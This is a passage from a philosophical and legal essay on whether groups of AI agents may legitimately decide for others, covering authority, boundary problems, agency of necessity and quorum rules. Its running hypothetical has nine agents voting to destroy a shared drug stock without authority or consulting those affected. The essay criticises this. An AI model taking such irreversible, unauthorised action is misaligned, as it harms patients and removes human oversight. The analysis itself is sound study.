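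Estlund more readily accepts a decent public procedure. People have a duty to respect the verdict of a properly conducted trial even if the jury got it wrong, and a vigilante who knows better may not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to find the truth. Tossing a coin would be fair to both sides, but nobody would owe the result much respect. A procedure therefore has to do better than chance, though it need not be the most accurate one. Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism. Under it, a public procedure of modest accuracy can have an authority that nine unauthorised agents lack, even if the agents are 99% accurate.

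Most people never agreed to the jury system, so Estlund also needs to explain why it binds them. He proposes "normative consent", which means that if it would be wrong to refuse an authority, the refusal has no effect and the person has the same obligations as if they had agreed. A hospital that rejects reliable safety advice may well be acting wrongly, so it could have a duty to withdraw the drug. The agents would still have no right to destroy the drug, because Estlund limits normative consent to creating obligations. He compares this to a car's owner who wrongly refuses to lend it, where other people still may not take the car.

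The account is weakest on which points of view are qualified, because Estlund deliberately leaves the list open. Caplan thought the requirement came very close to a circular defence of democracy. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund notes that David Copp describes one of its key features as a stipulation, and that Gerald Gaus finds the argument for it "very modest". Someone who already believes that competence should rule could write the list so that doubting a proven expert is disqualifying.

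### An equal say

Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny defend democracy without relying on the quality of its decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano argues that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals, and Kolodny argues that only a democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. Even if the agents never made a mistake, both would object that nine agents decided about the antibiotics and the hospitals, clinics and patients had no part in it.

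Richard Arneson and Steven Wall judge institutions by how close they come to an ideal, equal distribution, and they see no loss of legitimacy in unequal political power if it would bring a society closer to that ideal. They could ask why a clinic should prefer an equal say in a bad decision to a reliable supply of medicine. Egalitarians answer that political equality is one of the most important kinds of equality. A clinic that gets its medicine only because nine agents currently choose well has no protection if they stop choosing well.

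People can have an equal say without voting on every alarm. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest that legislatures and regulators should set general rules and leave the technical decisions to experts. The law already lets insurers set premiums within legal limits, without a public body voting on each one. A health authority could similarly decide in advance which warnings permit a quarantine and which permit destruction. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect process can still provide some.

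### Bodies without voters

Some powerful institutions have no electorate. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical analysis of Buchanan and Keohane's work, describes a widely shared worry that international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified their right to govern, and that the consent of member states is not enough to justify that right. Buchanan and Keohane seek a standard between state consent and full democracy. Theirs requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution itself must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and act consistently with its stated goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to check that it meets these conditions and to challenge the terms on which it operates.

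The agents' 99% record counts for more under Buchanan and Keohane's standard than under Simmons's or Kolodny's, because it is direct evidence of a benefit. The agents would still fail, because no accountable body is responsible for them and they have published no terms for a clinic to challenge. The reserve as a whole might pass, but the standard applies to institutions, and a legitimate institution can contain nine agents that exceed their powers. The standard also allows a body to rule people who benefit from it but have little say in it. That may be the best available for world trade, since nobody knows how to run a global democracy, but it is harder to justify for a reserve whose members are few enough to meet in one room.

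Political scientists who study the European Union have simpler terms for the same balance. Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between, including how transparent, accountable and open to those affected it is. The nine agents have strong output legitimacy and no input legitimacy, and their throughput legitimacy depends on whether anyone can read and question their records. Input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other. Schmidt argues that a good process cannot make up for missing participation or poor results, but a bad process can discredit both. These terms help identify what a procedure lacks, but they don't show how much output legitimacy would make up for a lack of input legitimacy,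 which the argument about competent agents would need.

### Rule by algorithm

Philosophers were asking what gives anyone the right to use software to decide for others before groups of agents became common. Stone and Mittelstadt, following Seth Lazar, separate three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it and for what ends. They find that research on automated decisions has concentrated on fairness, accuracy and efficiency, which all concern how power is used. Good results on these measures cannot show that the right party holds the power.

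Automation can also change who holds power. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by defendants, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a lender or insurer with legitimate powers may need no new permission to automate them, but they argue that the new relationship needs its own justification if the parties or the kind of power changes. This applies to the nine agents even if each hospital properly authorised its agent to manage its own share, because the agents gained power over everyone's share by acting together.

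Stone and Mittelstadt are more doubtful about public reason, the approach associated with Rawls, which asks for justifications that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls intended it for the basic structure of society. Reasonable people can agree that citizens should have equal rights and still disagree about how much risk of contamination is acceptable, so Stone and Mittelstadt expect that public reasons won't be enough to settle such questions.

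In a 2016 article on the threat of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, John Danaher extends Estlund's case against rule by experts. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that algorithms may improve the results while making participation and understanding impossible. In his work on duties of explanation, Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person who lost out, because its members must be able to tell whether those with power over them have proper authority and use it legitimately. The nine agents could explain at length why they thought the stock was contaminated, but not why they were entitled to make the decision.

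A system might instead work out what everyone wants and act on that. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine tools that infer a group's shared view from its members' opinions. They think such tools can help people discover where they agree, but warn against using them for binding decisions. In their view, a group has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it, and each method gives a different result. QOC DAO plans to turn its generated stakeholder agents' scores directly into decisions, which is the kind of use they warn against.

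### Authorised at 60%, unauthorised at 99%

Suppose the hospitals and clinics together set up a second group, under rules from an elected government, and it judges contamination correctly only 60% of the time. A consent theorist would say that this group has the right to decide because the hospitals and clinics agreed to it. Christiano and Kolodny would look to the equal say they had in creating it. Raz's account could instead favor the nine agents, since a hospital that wants to act on the best reasons should follow them.

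Estlund's position is in between. He requires a procedure to be more accurate than chance, which 60% is, and also to be the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view could accept. Once an independent audit has confirmed the agents' record, the members could hardly object to letting the authorised group consult the agents. If the group still did not consult them, its claim to authority would be weaker than before the audit.

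The authorised group can take the agents' advice or give them limited powers in advance, and every account discussed here allows this, so in practice nobody has to choose between the two groups. People still disagree about emergencies in which the agents cannot reach anyone with authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter on whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate in a crisis such as a pandemic, where the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong and the democratic process is failing to act. The antibiotic vote would be a poor candidate for such an exception because the evidence was a single warning and nobody had tried to reach the person on call, so the human process had not failed.

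### Decisions that may never be delegated

So far, the question has been how a right to decide can pass to someone else, but an older view is that part of that right cannot be transferred. Thomas Hobbes thought that people could not give up their right to self-preservation, even to an otherwise absolute ruler, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that anyone could represent a citizen's will. A similar question arises about handing decisions to machines.

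Pope Francis argued for a limit of this kind when he addressed G7 leaders in June 2024. He said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

Stone and Mittelstadt also think that some automated systems should not exist, but they would decide this case by case. A system that cannot meet the conditions of any theory of legitimacy is a candidate for abolition, and even when a system could be made legitimate, nobody is obliged to make it so. Francis's rule about killing does not depend on any such test. Arneson and Wall's reasoning implies instead that no decision is reserved for people in advance, because results settle who may decide.

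Human control could also mean that a person approves each decision, sets the rules beforehand or reviews the results afterwards. Francis calls for control in general terms and does not specify which of these he means.

A fixed list of decisions that need a human spares people from having to judge, in the middle of an emergency, whether the agents are competent enough to be an exception. But if the list required a person's approval for every life-or-death decision, people would sometimes die because of the delay. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock within seconds without anyone's approval, and few patients would want it to wait. The patient has consented to the device, though, and it acts only on that patient.

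It can also be hard to tell which decisions belong on the list. The agents' task was to manage a stock of drugs, which sounds like routine work rather than a decision about life. But if they had destroyed the stock, they would have decided which patients went without treatment.

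## Who is missing, and can an agent speak for them?

The twelve clinics had no part in the vote on the antibiotics, and neither did the patients, the drug's manufacturer, the insurers who would pay for new stock, or the fifty-one hospitals whose agents stayed silent. Some of them have a better claim than others to take part. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who is entitled to take part in which decision.

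### A vote cannot choose its own voters

The members of the reserve could vote on whether to admit the clinics, but someone would first have to decide who votes on that. If only the hospitals vote, they are judging a claim against themselves, but if the clinics vote too, they already have the right in dispute. An earlier vote to decide who can vote would raise the same problem, as would any vote before that.

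Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, argue that this regress is less serious than it seems. It would make democracy impossible only if every democratic decision needed a democratically chosen electorate, and they reject that requirement. If a monarch sets fair voting rules just before giving up power, the decisions people then make under those rules are still democratic. Similarly, the founders of the antibiotic reserve could decide who belongs to it without holding a vote first, though they could still decide wrongly. To judge whether they did, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson look to the reasons for valuing democracy, and they expect people with different reasons to draw the boundary in different places.

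*Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) describes the two most common proposals for who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whom the decision relevantly affects. The all-subjected principle includes only those who are subject to the decision, which usually means those who must obey it.

In *Democratically Binding*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a broad version of the all-affected principle, which would give a say to everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He includes possible decisions because who is affected depends on what is decided. The clinics may never notice if the nine agents quarantine the stock for half an hour, but they lose their supply if the agents destroy it. A rule that gave a say only to those affected by the actual outcome could not identify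 the voters until the vote was over. On Goodin's version, the clinics are entitled to a say as soon as destruction is an option.

Goodin accepts that nearly everyone is affected by some possible outcome of nearly every decision, and that the ideal would be a single worldwide electorate. He thinks including people with no interest in the result does no harm, since they will vote at random and make no difference. That is doubtful for AI agents, because fifty agents with nothing at stake would probably not vote at random if they all ran on the same model.

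The principle also includes people whose interest seems irrelevant. An abstract in the Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer affects Sherlock, but he has no right to a say in it. A trader who has bet on the price of antibiotics is in the same position. The clinics differ from the trader because they depend on the reserve for medicine.

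The all-subjected principle leaves the clinics out. An order to destroy the stock obliges the hospitals to release what they own, but it requires nothing of the clinics, which run out of drugs. In Bowman's edited volume, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius call a similar result a serious embarrassment for the principle, because polluters would have a vote on a pollution law but the people who drink the water would not. A defender could reply that anyone might become a polluter one day and so be bound by the law. Goodin and Arrhenius answer that this gives people a vote for the wrong reason. The clinics' claim likewise comes from the patients they treat now, not from the chance that they might someday own part of the reserve.

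People can have a say in some decisions without having a say in all of them. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin suggests that people in other countries could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide authority by subject. Similarly, the clinics could vote on destroying or rationing the stock but not on the hospitals' accounts.

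The agents themselves are probably not among those missing from the decision. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also writing in Bowman's volume, argue that an AI system would need both the capacity to act and interests that matter morally before it could belong to an electorate, and they are unsure that any system will ever have both. Until one does, an agent's vote counts only as the vote of a person who authorized the agent to cast it.

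### Actors, authors and apparent authority

Thomas Hobbes described this relationship in *Leviathan* in 1651. He called the person who acts for another the "actor", and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds the "author". If the actor has authority to make an agreement, it binds the author as if the author had made it. Baronchelli finds this a fair description of an AI agent. On Hobbes's terms, a hospital that authorised its agent to reorder stock is the author of those orders, but not of a decision to destroy everything. No one acts for the clinics, so they are not the author of any decision.

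Agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another, has more exact tests. An agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct lead the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may do it, even if the principal has privately forbidden it. Either way, the belief must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create authority just by claiming to have it.

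Suppose one hospital tells the warehouse to follow its agent's instructions, but has privately limited the agent to orders and transfers. If the agent tells the warehouse to destroy the hospital's share, the warehouse can probably rely on apparent authority. It cannot rely on that authority to destroy the other hospitals' shares unless they gave similar assurances. A hospital's assurances to the warehouse also cannot make its agent a representative of the clinics.

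These tests assume that the agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A court that took this view would look at what the hospital had authorised and communicated, and would not have to decide whether software can reasonably believe something. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to actual authority is a written permission that it can check before acting.

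### Acting for people out of reach

In some emergencies, the law lets one person act for another without any permission. English courts developed agency of necessity largely from cases about ships' captains, who sometimes had to sell or pledge cargo far from its owners. Its conditions are roughly these:

- The person acting usually already has charge of the property.
- There is a real emergency.
- It is impracticable to get the owner's instructions in time.
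- The action is reasonable, and the person takes it in good faith for the owner's benefit.

Courts have applied the requirements for agency of necessity strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway sold a delayed load of tomatoes that had started to go bad. It had to compensate the owner because it could have asked him first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm sold furs it was holding for a dealer in Bucharest, whom it could not contact during the First World War. The court rejected the plea of necessity because the firm could have stored the furs and had not acted in good faith.

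An AI agent could meet some of these conditions better than a person could. It can call every number on a list within seconds and keep a record of each attempt. Good faith is harder to establish, because it depends on whose interests the agent was serving, and that may not be clear from a log of its messages. If a hospital had instructed its agent to minimise the hospital's legal risk, the agent would not be acting for the other owners even if it destroyed the right batch.

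The vote to destroy the antibiotics would fail no matter who had cast it, because the agents had time to ask and, like the fur dealers, could have stored the goods.

Doctors may treat unconscious patients under a related rule. In the English case *In re F* (1990), Lord Goff said that there must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the patient, and that the action must be one a reasonable person would take in the patient's best interests. A doctor may not go against the patient's known wishes, or step in when someone more appropriate is available and willing. If the patient will soon wake, the doctor may do only what cannot reasonably wait. An Ontario court enforced the limit on known wishes in *Malette v Shulman* (1990). It awarded damages to a woman who was given blood while unconscious, despite carrying a card refusing it, even though the transfusion may have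 saved her life.

An AI agent could search a patient's records for such a refusal faster than a doctor could. But emergency treatment is meant to benefit the person who receives it. Destroying the stock would protect some patients and harm others, and the rule doesn't authorise anyone to make that trade-off.

### Authorised bargains, unauthorised terms

Even agents with proper authority can together produce terms that nobody authorised, as the pricing agents in simulated markets did. Baronchelli expects agents to develop standard terms and shared ideas of what counts as a serious offer in the same way. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each let a program set their price for a biology text, *The Making of a Fly*. The programs tracked each other's prices, and the price reached $23,698,655.93, which presumably neither seller wanted.

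A principal can accept the consequences of a bargain only for itself, so its authority over the bargain does not extend to others whom the bargain affects. Suppose a clinic lets its agent pay up to $20 a dose. If the sellers' agents learn from many such purchases that buyers will pay $20, another clinic will face that price without having agreed to anything. If the first clinic regrets its part in this, dismissing its agent will not bring the price down.

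Human markets have always produced prices that no one authorised, and few people think that makes the price of bread illegitimate. But a regulator can investigate a suspicious price, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term. Baronchelli's test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it. A clinic harmed by a price could do this if a health authority supervised the market, even though the authority had never approved the price.

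### Measuring consent by stake

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, proposes a measure of how far the affected parties have authorised a decision. Each party *i* has a stake *s*ᵢ, and the affected set contains everyone whose stake is above zero. The term *c*ᵢ is 1 if the party consented and 0 if it did not. The consenting share of the stakes is then:

*q* = Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ÷ Σ *s*ᵢ

Both sums run over the affected set. A decision is authorised if *q* reaches a chosen threshold. The axiom sets the threshold at 1, so every affected party must consent. Farzulla allows lower thresholds for majority or supermajority rules, but treats them as departures from the axiom.

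For the antibiotics, we can measure a party's stake by the number of its patients each week who would have no substitute if the reserve disappeared. Suppose this is two for each hospital, since hospitals have other suppliers, and five for each clinic. The hospitals' stakes then add up to 120 and the clinics' to 60. Suppose also, generously, that each of the seven votes for destruction counts as consent from the hospital whose agent cast it.

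| Parties counted as affected | Total stakes | Share if seven hospitals consent | Share if all sixty hospitals consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine hospitals whose agents voted | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| All sixty hospitals | 120 | 12% | 100% |
| Sixty hospitals and twelve clinics | 180 | 8% | 67% |

Leaving out the clinics makes the consenting share one and a half times as large, however many hospitals consent. Only seven consented, so the decision fails any reasonable threshold either way. If all sixty had consented, leaving out the clinics would make a two-thirds share look unanimous. Farzulla warns that an error about who is affected can become an error about whether the decision was authorised.

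The choice of unit can have the same effect. If stakes were measured by the value of stock owned, the clinics would have a stake of zero and drop out of the affected set. The measure also gives a willing member and one with no other supplier the same score of 1. Farzulla defines a second score that gives partial credit for influence, so a clinic whose emails the agents sometimes read might count as 0.3. He cautions against calling this score consent. His experiments recorded no acts of authorisation, so they provide no evidence of how the measure works on real decisions.

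Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, using social choice, the mathematical study of group decisions. They consider which of several options a group should find acceptable, and they count every voter equally. They would reject an option if too few voters approve of it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option exists.

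They propose giving minorities a right to block options. A group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. The twelve clinics would be a sixth of 72 voters, so they would all have to prefer more than five-sixths of the options to destruction. If there are seven options and destruction is every clinic's last choice, they can block it. If the only options are destruction and quarantine, they cannot, because blocking either one then takes more than half the voters. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore weaken the clinics' protection by keeping the list short.

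The rule about better options would still help them. If everyone finds quarantine acceptable and some voters reject destruction, the group should not accept destruction. Farzulla's measure doesn't allow this comparison because it scores one decision at a time, but it does give the clinics a third of the total weight in the example, compared with a sixth under equal voting. Dong and colleagues tested their ideas on five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas, and found that methods that don't guarantee one of these protections in theory also violated it in practice. Neither approach helps a clinic that isn't included among the voters.

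### What happens when agents represent people

One remedy would be to give each clinic an agent. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of representation, which they call AI-delegated deliberation, on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns to a memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a shared position. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

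Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. On a scale where 1 means the same in content, the average similarity was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview. This comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the users who asked for one may have differed from the rest. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that agents fell back on the models' own views when they lacked information. A longer memory did not make the opinions more distinctive.

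Of the 91 people who had used one of the site's own agents to submit an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When a new statement appears, the site places it in the middle of each participating agent's ranking until that agent next checks in. A user can therefore have a recorded position on a statement that neither the user nor the agent has read.

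The winning statements tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated the site's method the most representative of ten methods, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. A group of agents for the hospitals and clinics might likewise agree to protect both patient safety and supply without settling the question of the stock.

People seem fairly willing to let agents represent them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide an AI safety budget by joining a discussion directly, by sending an agent, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. On a separate questionnaire, sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between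 the single AI and joining directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other speakers in the discussions were all AI agents playing invented people, so no participant faced the consequences of a decision that went against them.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see whose preferences shaped the result. Agents had more influence if they were told to write at length or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and agents on Mistral Large the least. Giving every party one agent would therefore not give them an equal say.

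### The snowboard and the broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for employees' real belongings that the company ran for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, without asking anyone to approve a price. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

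Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model at the time, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

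The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Baronchelli's explanation is that they could not see the deal they might have had, but this cannot fully explain the ratings, because the survey showed participants their results from all four versions, though not which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily happen by chance. Perhaps a few dollars on second-hand goods mattered little to them. The participants were also volunteers from one company, and both models are now old. Still, a clinic should not assume that its agent has served it well because it is satisfied with the result.

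Better instructions might not fix the clinic's problem either. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher initial asking prices of sellers who did so. Anthis and colleagues found that assertive instructions did help in policy discussions, so whether they help may depend on the setting.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste almost perfectly from a short interview, but he had no use for a second board and could have said so if the agent had asked him before closing the deal.

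### What a predicted preference can replace

Goodin discusses guardians, who represent people unable to act for themselves, such as young heirs. A guardian must know enough to judge what is in the person's interests and be willing to act on that judgment, even against the guardian's own interests. Courts usually look for both qualities in family or close friends. A good prediction of someone's preferences can supply part of the knowledge but not the willingness, since the same prediction would be just as useful to someone negotiating against that person.

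In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the builders of Habermolt agree with critics that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them. They also point out that an interviewer can influence the preference it records. A parent asked about children's mental health online may lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but the same parent may lean against a ban if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

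Preferences also change when people take part. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' preferred budget splits changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves, and by 13.9 when an agent joined in their place. Even a perfect record of someone's earlier views may differ from what they would conclude after hearing the arguments.

Predictions are therefore safer as a reason to hold back than as permission to act. If an agent with the clinics' records had predicted that the clinics would object to losing their only supply, the nine agents would have had good reason to choose quarantine, and a mistaken prediction would have done little harm. A prediction that the clinics would agree would not have let the nine count the clinics' 60 units of stake as consent, because the clinics would still have had no chance to refuse.

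## How many agents must take part before a decision counts?

Even if every hospital and clinic had an agent, most of them could be absent when a decision came up. Only nine of the reserve's sixty agents voted on the antibiotics, and nobody knows how the other fifty-one would have voted. A quorum, or minimum level of participation, protects absent members by preventing a small group from acting in everyone's name.

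The leading American case on quorums is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballin* (1892). The opinion quotes a treatise on city government for the rule that a minority of a council, committee or group of agents is "powerless to bind the majority" unless a special rule provides otherwise. The treatise was about human agents, but under the same rule nine AI agents out of sixty could not bind the rest.

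### Three ways to count

A participation quorum sets how many members must take part, whichever way they vote. An approval threshold sets how much support a proposal needs, as a share of either the votes cast or the whole membership. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005) that the choice between these two bases matters at least as much as the choice between a half and two-thirds. In a body of 100 with a quorum of 51, a majority of the votes cast can be as few as 26. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast raises that minimum only to 34, but requiring a majority of all members raises it to 51.

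The U.S. House of Representatives combines a participation quorum with a majority of votes cast. It has 435 seats, so 218 members make a quorum when there are no vacancies. If exactly 218 vote, 110 of them, about a quarter of the membership, can pass a bill. If some of those present don't vote, fewer can pass it.

*Ballin* arose from an 1890 House vote to tax worsted cloth at the rate for woollens. The vote was 138 to 0, but 189 members did not vote, and 138 was too few for a quorum. Opponents had often blocked bills by sitting silently in the chamber. This time the Speaker read out the names of 74 silent members, which brought the number present to 212. Importers who faced the higher tax argued that the bill had never passed, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that a quorum depends on how many members are present, not how many vote, that the House may choose any reasonable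 way of counting them, and that a majority of a quorum acts for the whole body.

The House often works with far fewer than 218 people in the room. *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives* (Rybicki, 2023) explains that the House presumes a quorum is present until a member shows otherwise, and that a handful of members can settle a question by calling out "aye" or "no". But any member can object during the vote that there is no quorum. If the Speaker then counts too few members, an electronic vote follows, and absent members usually have at least 15 minutes to reach the floor. Absent members therefore depend on someone in the room being willing to object. If the reserve had had such a rule, either of the two agents that opposed destruction in the antibiotic vote could have objected.

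The vote was 7 to 2, and whether it counts depends on the rule:

| Rule for sixty agents | What a proposal needs | Result of the 7–2 vote | Fewest yes votes that can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, no quorum | More yes than no votes | Passes | 1 |
| Participation quorum of 31, then a majority of votes cast | 31 agents voting, and more yes than no votes | Fails, because only 9 voted | 16 |
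| Majority of all members | 31 yes votes | Fails, with 7 | 31 |

Requiring a larger majority of the votes cast, even three-quarters, would not have stopped the nine, because seven out of nine is 78%.

Counting all members gives the absent the most protection, since every absence counts as a no vote, but it also makes any change harder, including a harmless one. If all nine agents had voted to quarantine the stock, their proposal would also have failed under this rule, and the reserve would have kept sending out drugs that might be contaminated. Before treating absences as no votes, a designer needs to know what will happen if nobody acts.

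### Who tends to be absent

Absences distort a result only when one side is missing a larger share of its members than the other. Vermeule gives the example of a 100-member body in which 51 attend and a measure passes by 26 to 25, although it would have lost by 74 to 26 if everyone had come. Meeting the quorum did not prevent this error. Human legislators are absent because of travel, illness or other meetings, and an organised minority can wait for a day when enough of its opponents are away.

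For AI agents, absence is even less likely to be random, so the voters can be unrepresentative even if nobody planned it. Agents that run on one company's servers all go offline if those servers fail. A vote that closes after 30 seconds includes only the fastest agents, which may be fast because they run on the same model, as seven of the nine did.

Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about parliamentary tactics around the start of the French Revolution, thought the danger was small because the true majority could reverse the decision the next day. Vermeule replies that some decisions are hard to reverse, such as paying out money or publishing a secret. Destroying a stock of drugs is another. If the nine had voted for a quarantine instead, the other fifty-one could have reversed the decision the next morning.

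### Winning by staying away

A participation quorum can also give opponents of a proposal a reason not to vote. Suppose the reserve requires at least 31 agents to vote and a majority of the votes cast to be in favor. Twenty-two agents want to destroy the stock, twelve do not, and the rest are offline. If all 34 vote, the proposal passes by 22 to 12, but if the twelve opponents stay away, it fails because only 22 agents have voted.

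An opponent can even cause the proposal to pass by voting against it. With 22 votes for and 8 against, the proposal fails because the total of 30 is one short of the quorum. One more no vote meets the quorum, and the proposal passes by 22 to 9.

People seem to respond to this incentive. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, examined referendums from 1970 to 2007 in the countries then in the European Union, and found that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, show with a mathematical model that a quorum can keep turnout below the required level when it would have exceeded that level without the quorum. In their model, a designer who wants a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half of it. For thirty of the sixty agents to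 vote, the quorum would have to be below fifteen, which offers absent members little protection.

Countries with quorums may differ from countries without them in other ways, so laboratory evidence is useful. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, put people in groups of nine and assigned each a preference for change or for the status quo. Voting had a random cost, and each person gained if their side won. With a quorum of four voters, supporters of the status quo tended to stay away.

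They also tested an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of yes votes (three out of nine) as well as a majority of the votes cast. Opponents have no reason to boycott under this rule, since a no vote cannot help the other side reach the minimum. The effect on their turnout almost disappeared. An approval quorum of a quarter, common in real referendums, would require fifteen yes votes from the sixty agents, so the seven would have fallen well short.

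An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that approval quorums also reduced turnout, though less than participation quorums did. The later experiment added a small reward for voting, so that about a quarter of the participants gained from voting whatever the result, like citizens who vote out of duty. The approval quorum may therefore work best if some members will vote regardless. That is easier to arrange for agents than for people, because a hospital can instruct its agent to vote whenever the agent is reachable, though it can also instruct the agent to abstain for tactical reasons.

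The remedy upheld in *Ballin* would help with such abstentions. If the reserve counted as present every agent that acknowledged a proposal, an agent could not break the quorum by keeping quiet, though it could still do so by disconnecting. In Texas in 2003, 51 legislators walked out of a 150-member chamber that needed 100 for a quorum, and the majority party, with 88 members, could do nothing for a time. According to Vermeule, the political damage from such an obvious manoeuvre soon brought them back. An agent that goes offline faces no such damage, and it may be impossible to tell a boycott from a network fault.

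### What a minority may demand

Some rules give a minority power without letting it decide the outcome. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) uses "submajority" for rules under which fewer than half the members can make something happen. One-fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a recorded vote. A fixed minority of states can often call an emergency session of an international organisation. At the Supreme Court, four of the nine justices can take up a case, which normally guarantees the person who brought it a full hearing. But the other five still control the outcome and can dismiss the case at any time over the objections of the four, as *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) points out.

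Vermeule knows of no legislature that formally lets a minority make new law. The usual argument for protecting minorities is that they may care much more about a matter than the majority does. That can justify letting them block a law that would burden them, but not letting them impose a burden on everyone else. Submajority rules instead give a minority the power to make the majority face a question in public.

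For the reserve, such a rule might let any two agents quarantine a batch and call the person on duty. The two agents that voted against destruction could then have stopped the other seven long enough to get an answer, without being able to decide what finally happened to the stock.

The majority might try to cancel the minority's step straight away. Vermeule notes that one way to avoid this is to use submajority rules for steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. Calling a human is one such step, because once the pharmacist knows about the alarm, the seven agents cannot undo that. The quarantine, by contrast, would need a time limit. It was harmless for four hours, but if two agents could extend it indefinitely, they would in effect be deciding that patients should go without the drugs. A faulty agent might also object to every delivery, so the reserve would need to be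 able to suspend an agent that kept raising false alarms.

### Quorums that overlap

Computer scientists use quorums to keep copies of the same record, such as a bank balance, consistent across several computers. The computers must agree on every change even though some of them may be faulty. A faulty computer might stay silent, or vote yes to one group and no to another. Quorums must therefore be so large that any two have a reliable member in common.

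Let *n* be the number of members, *f* the largest number that could be faulty, and *q* the size of the quorum. The quorum has to meet two conditions.

- The group must be able to reach it even if all *f* faulty members stay silent, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*.
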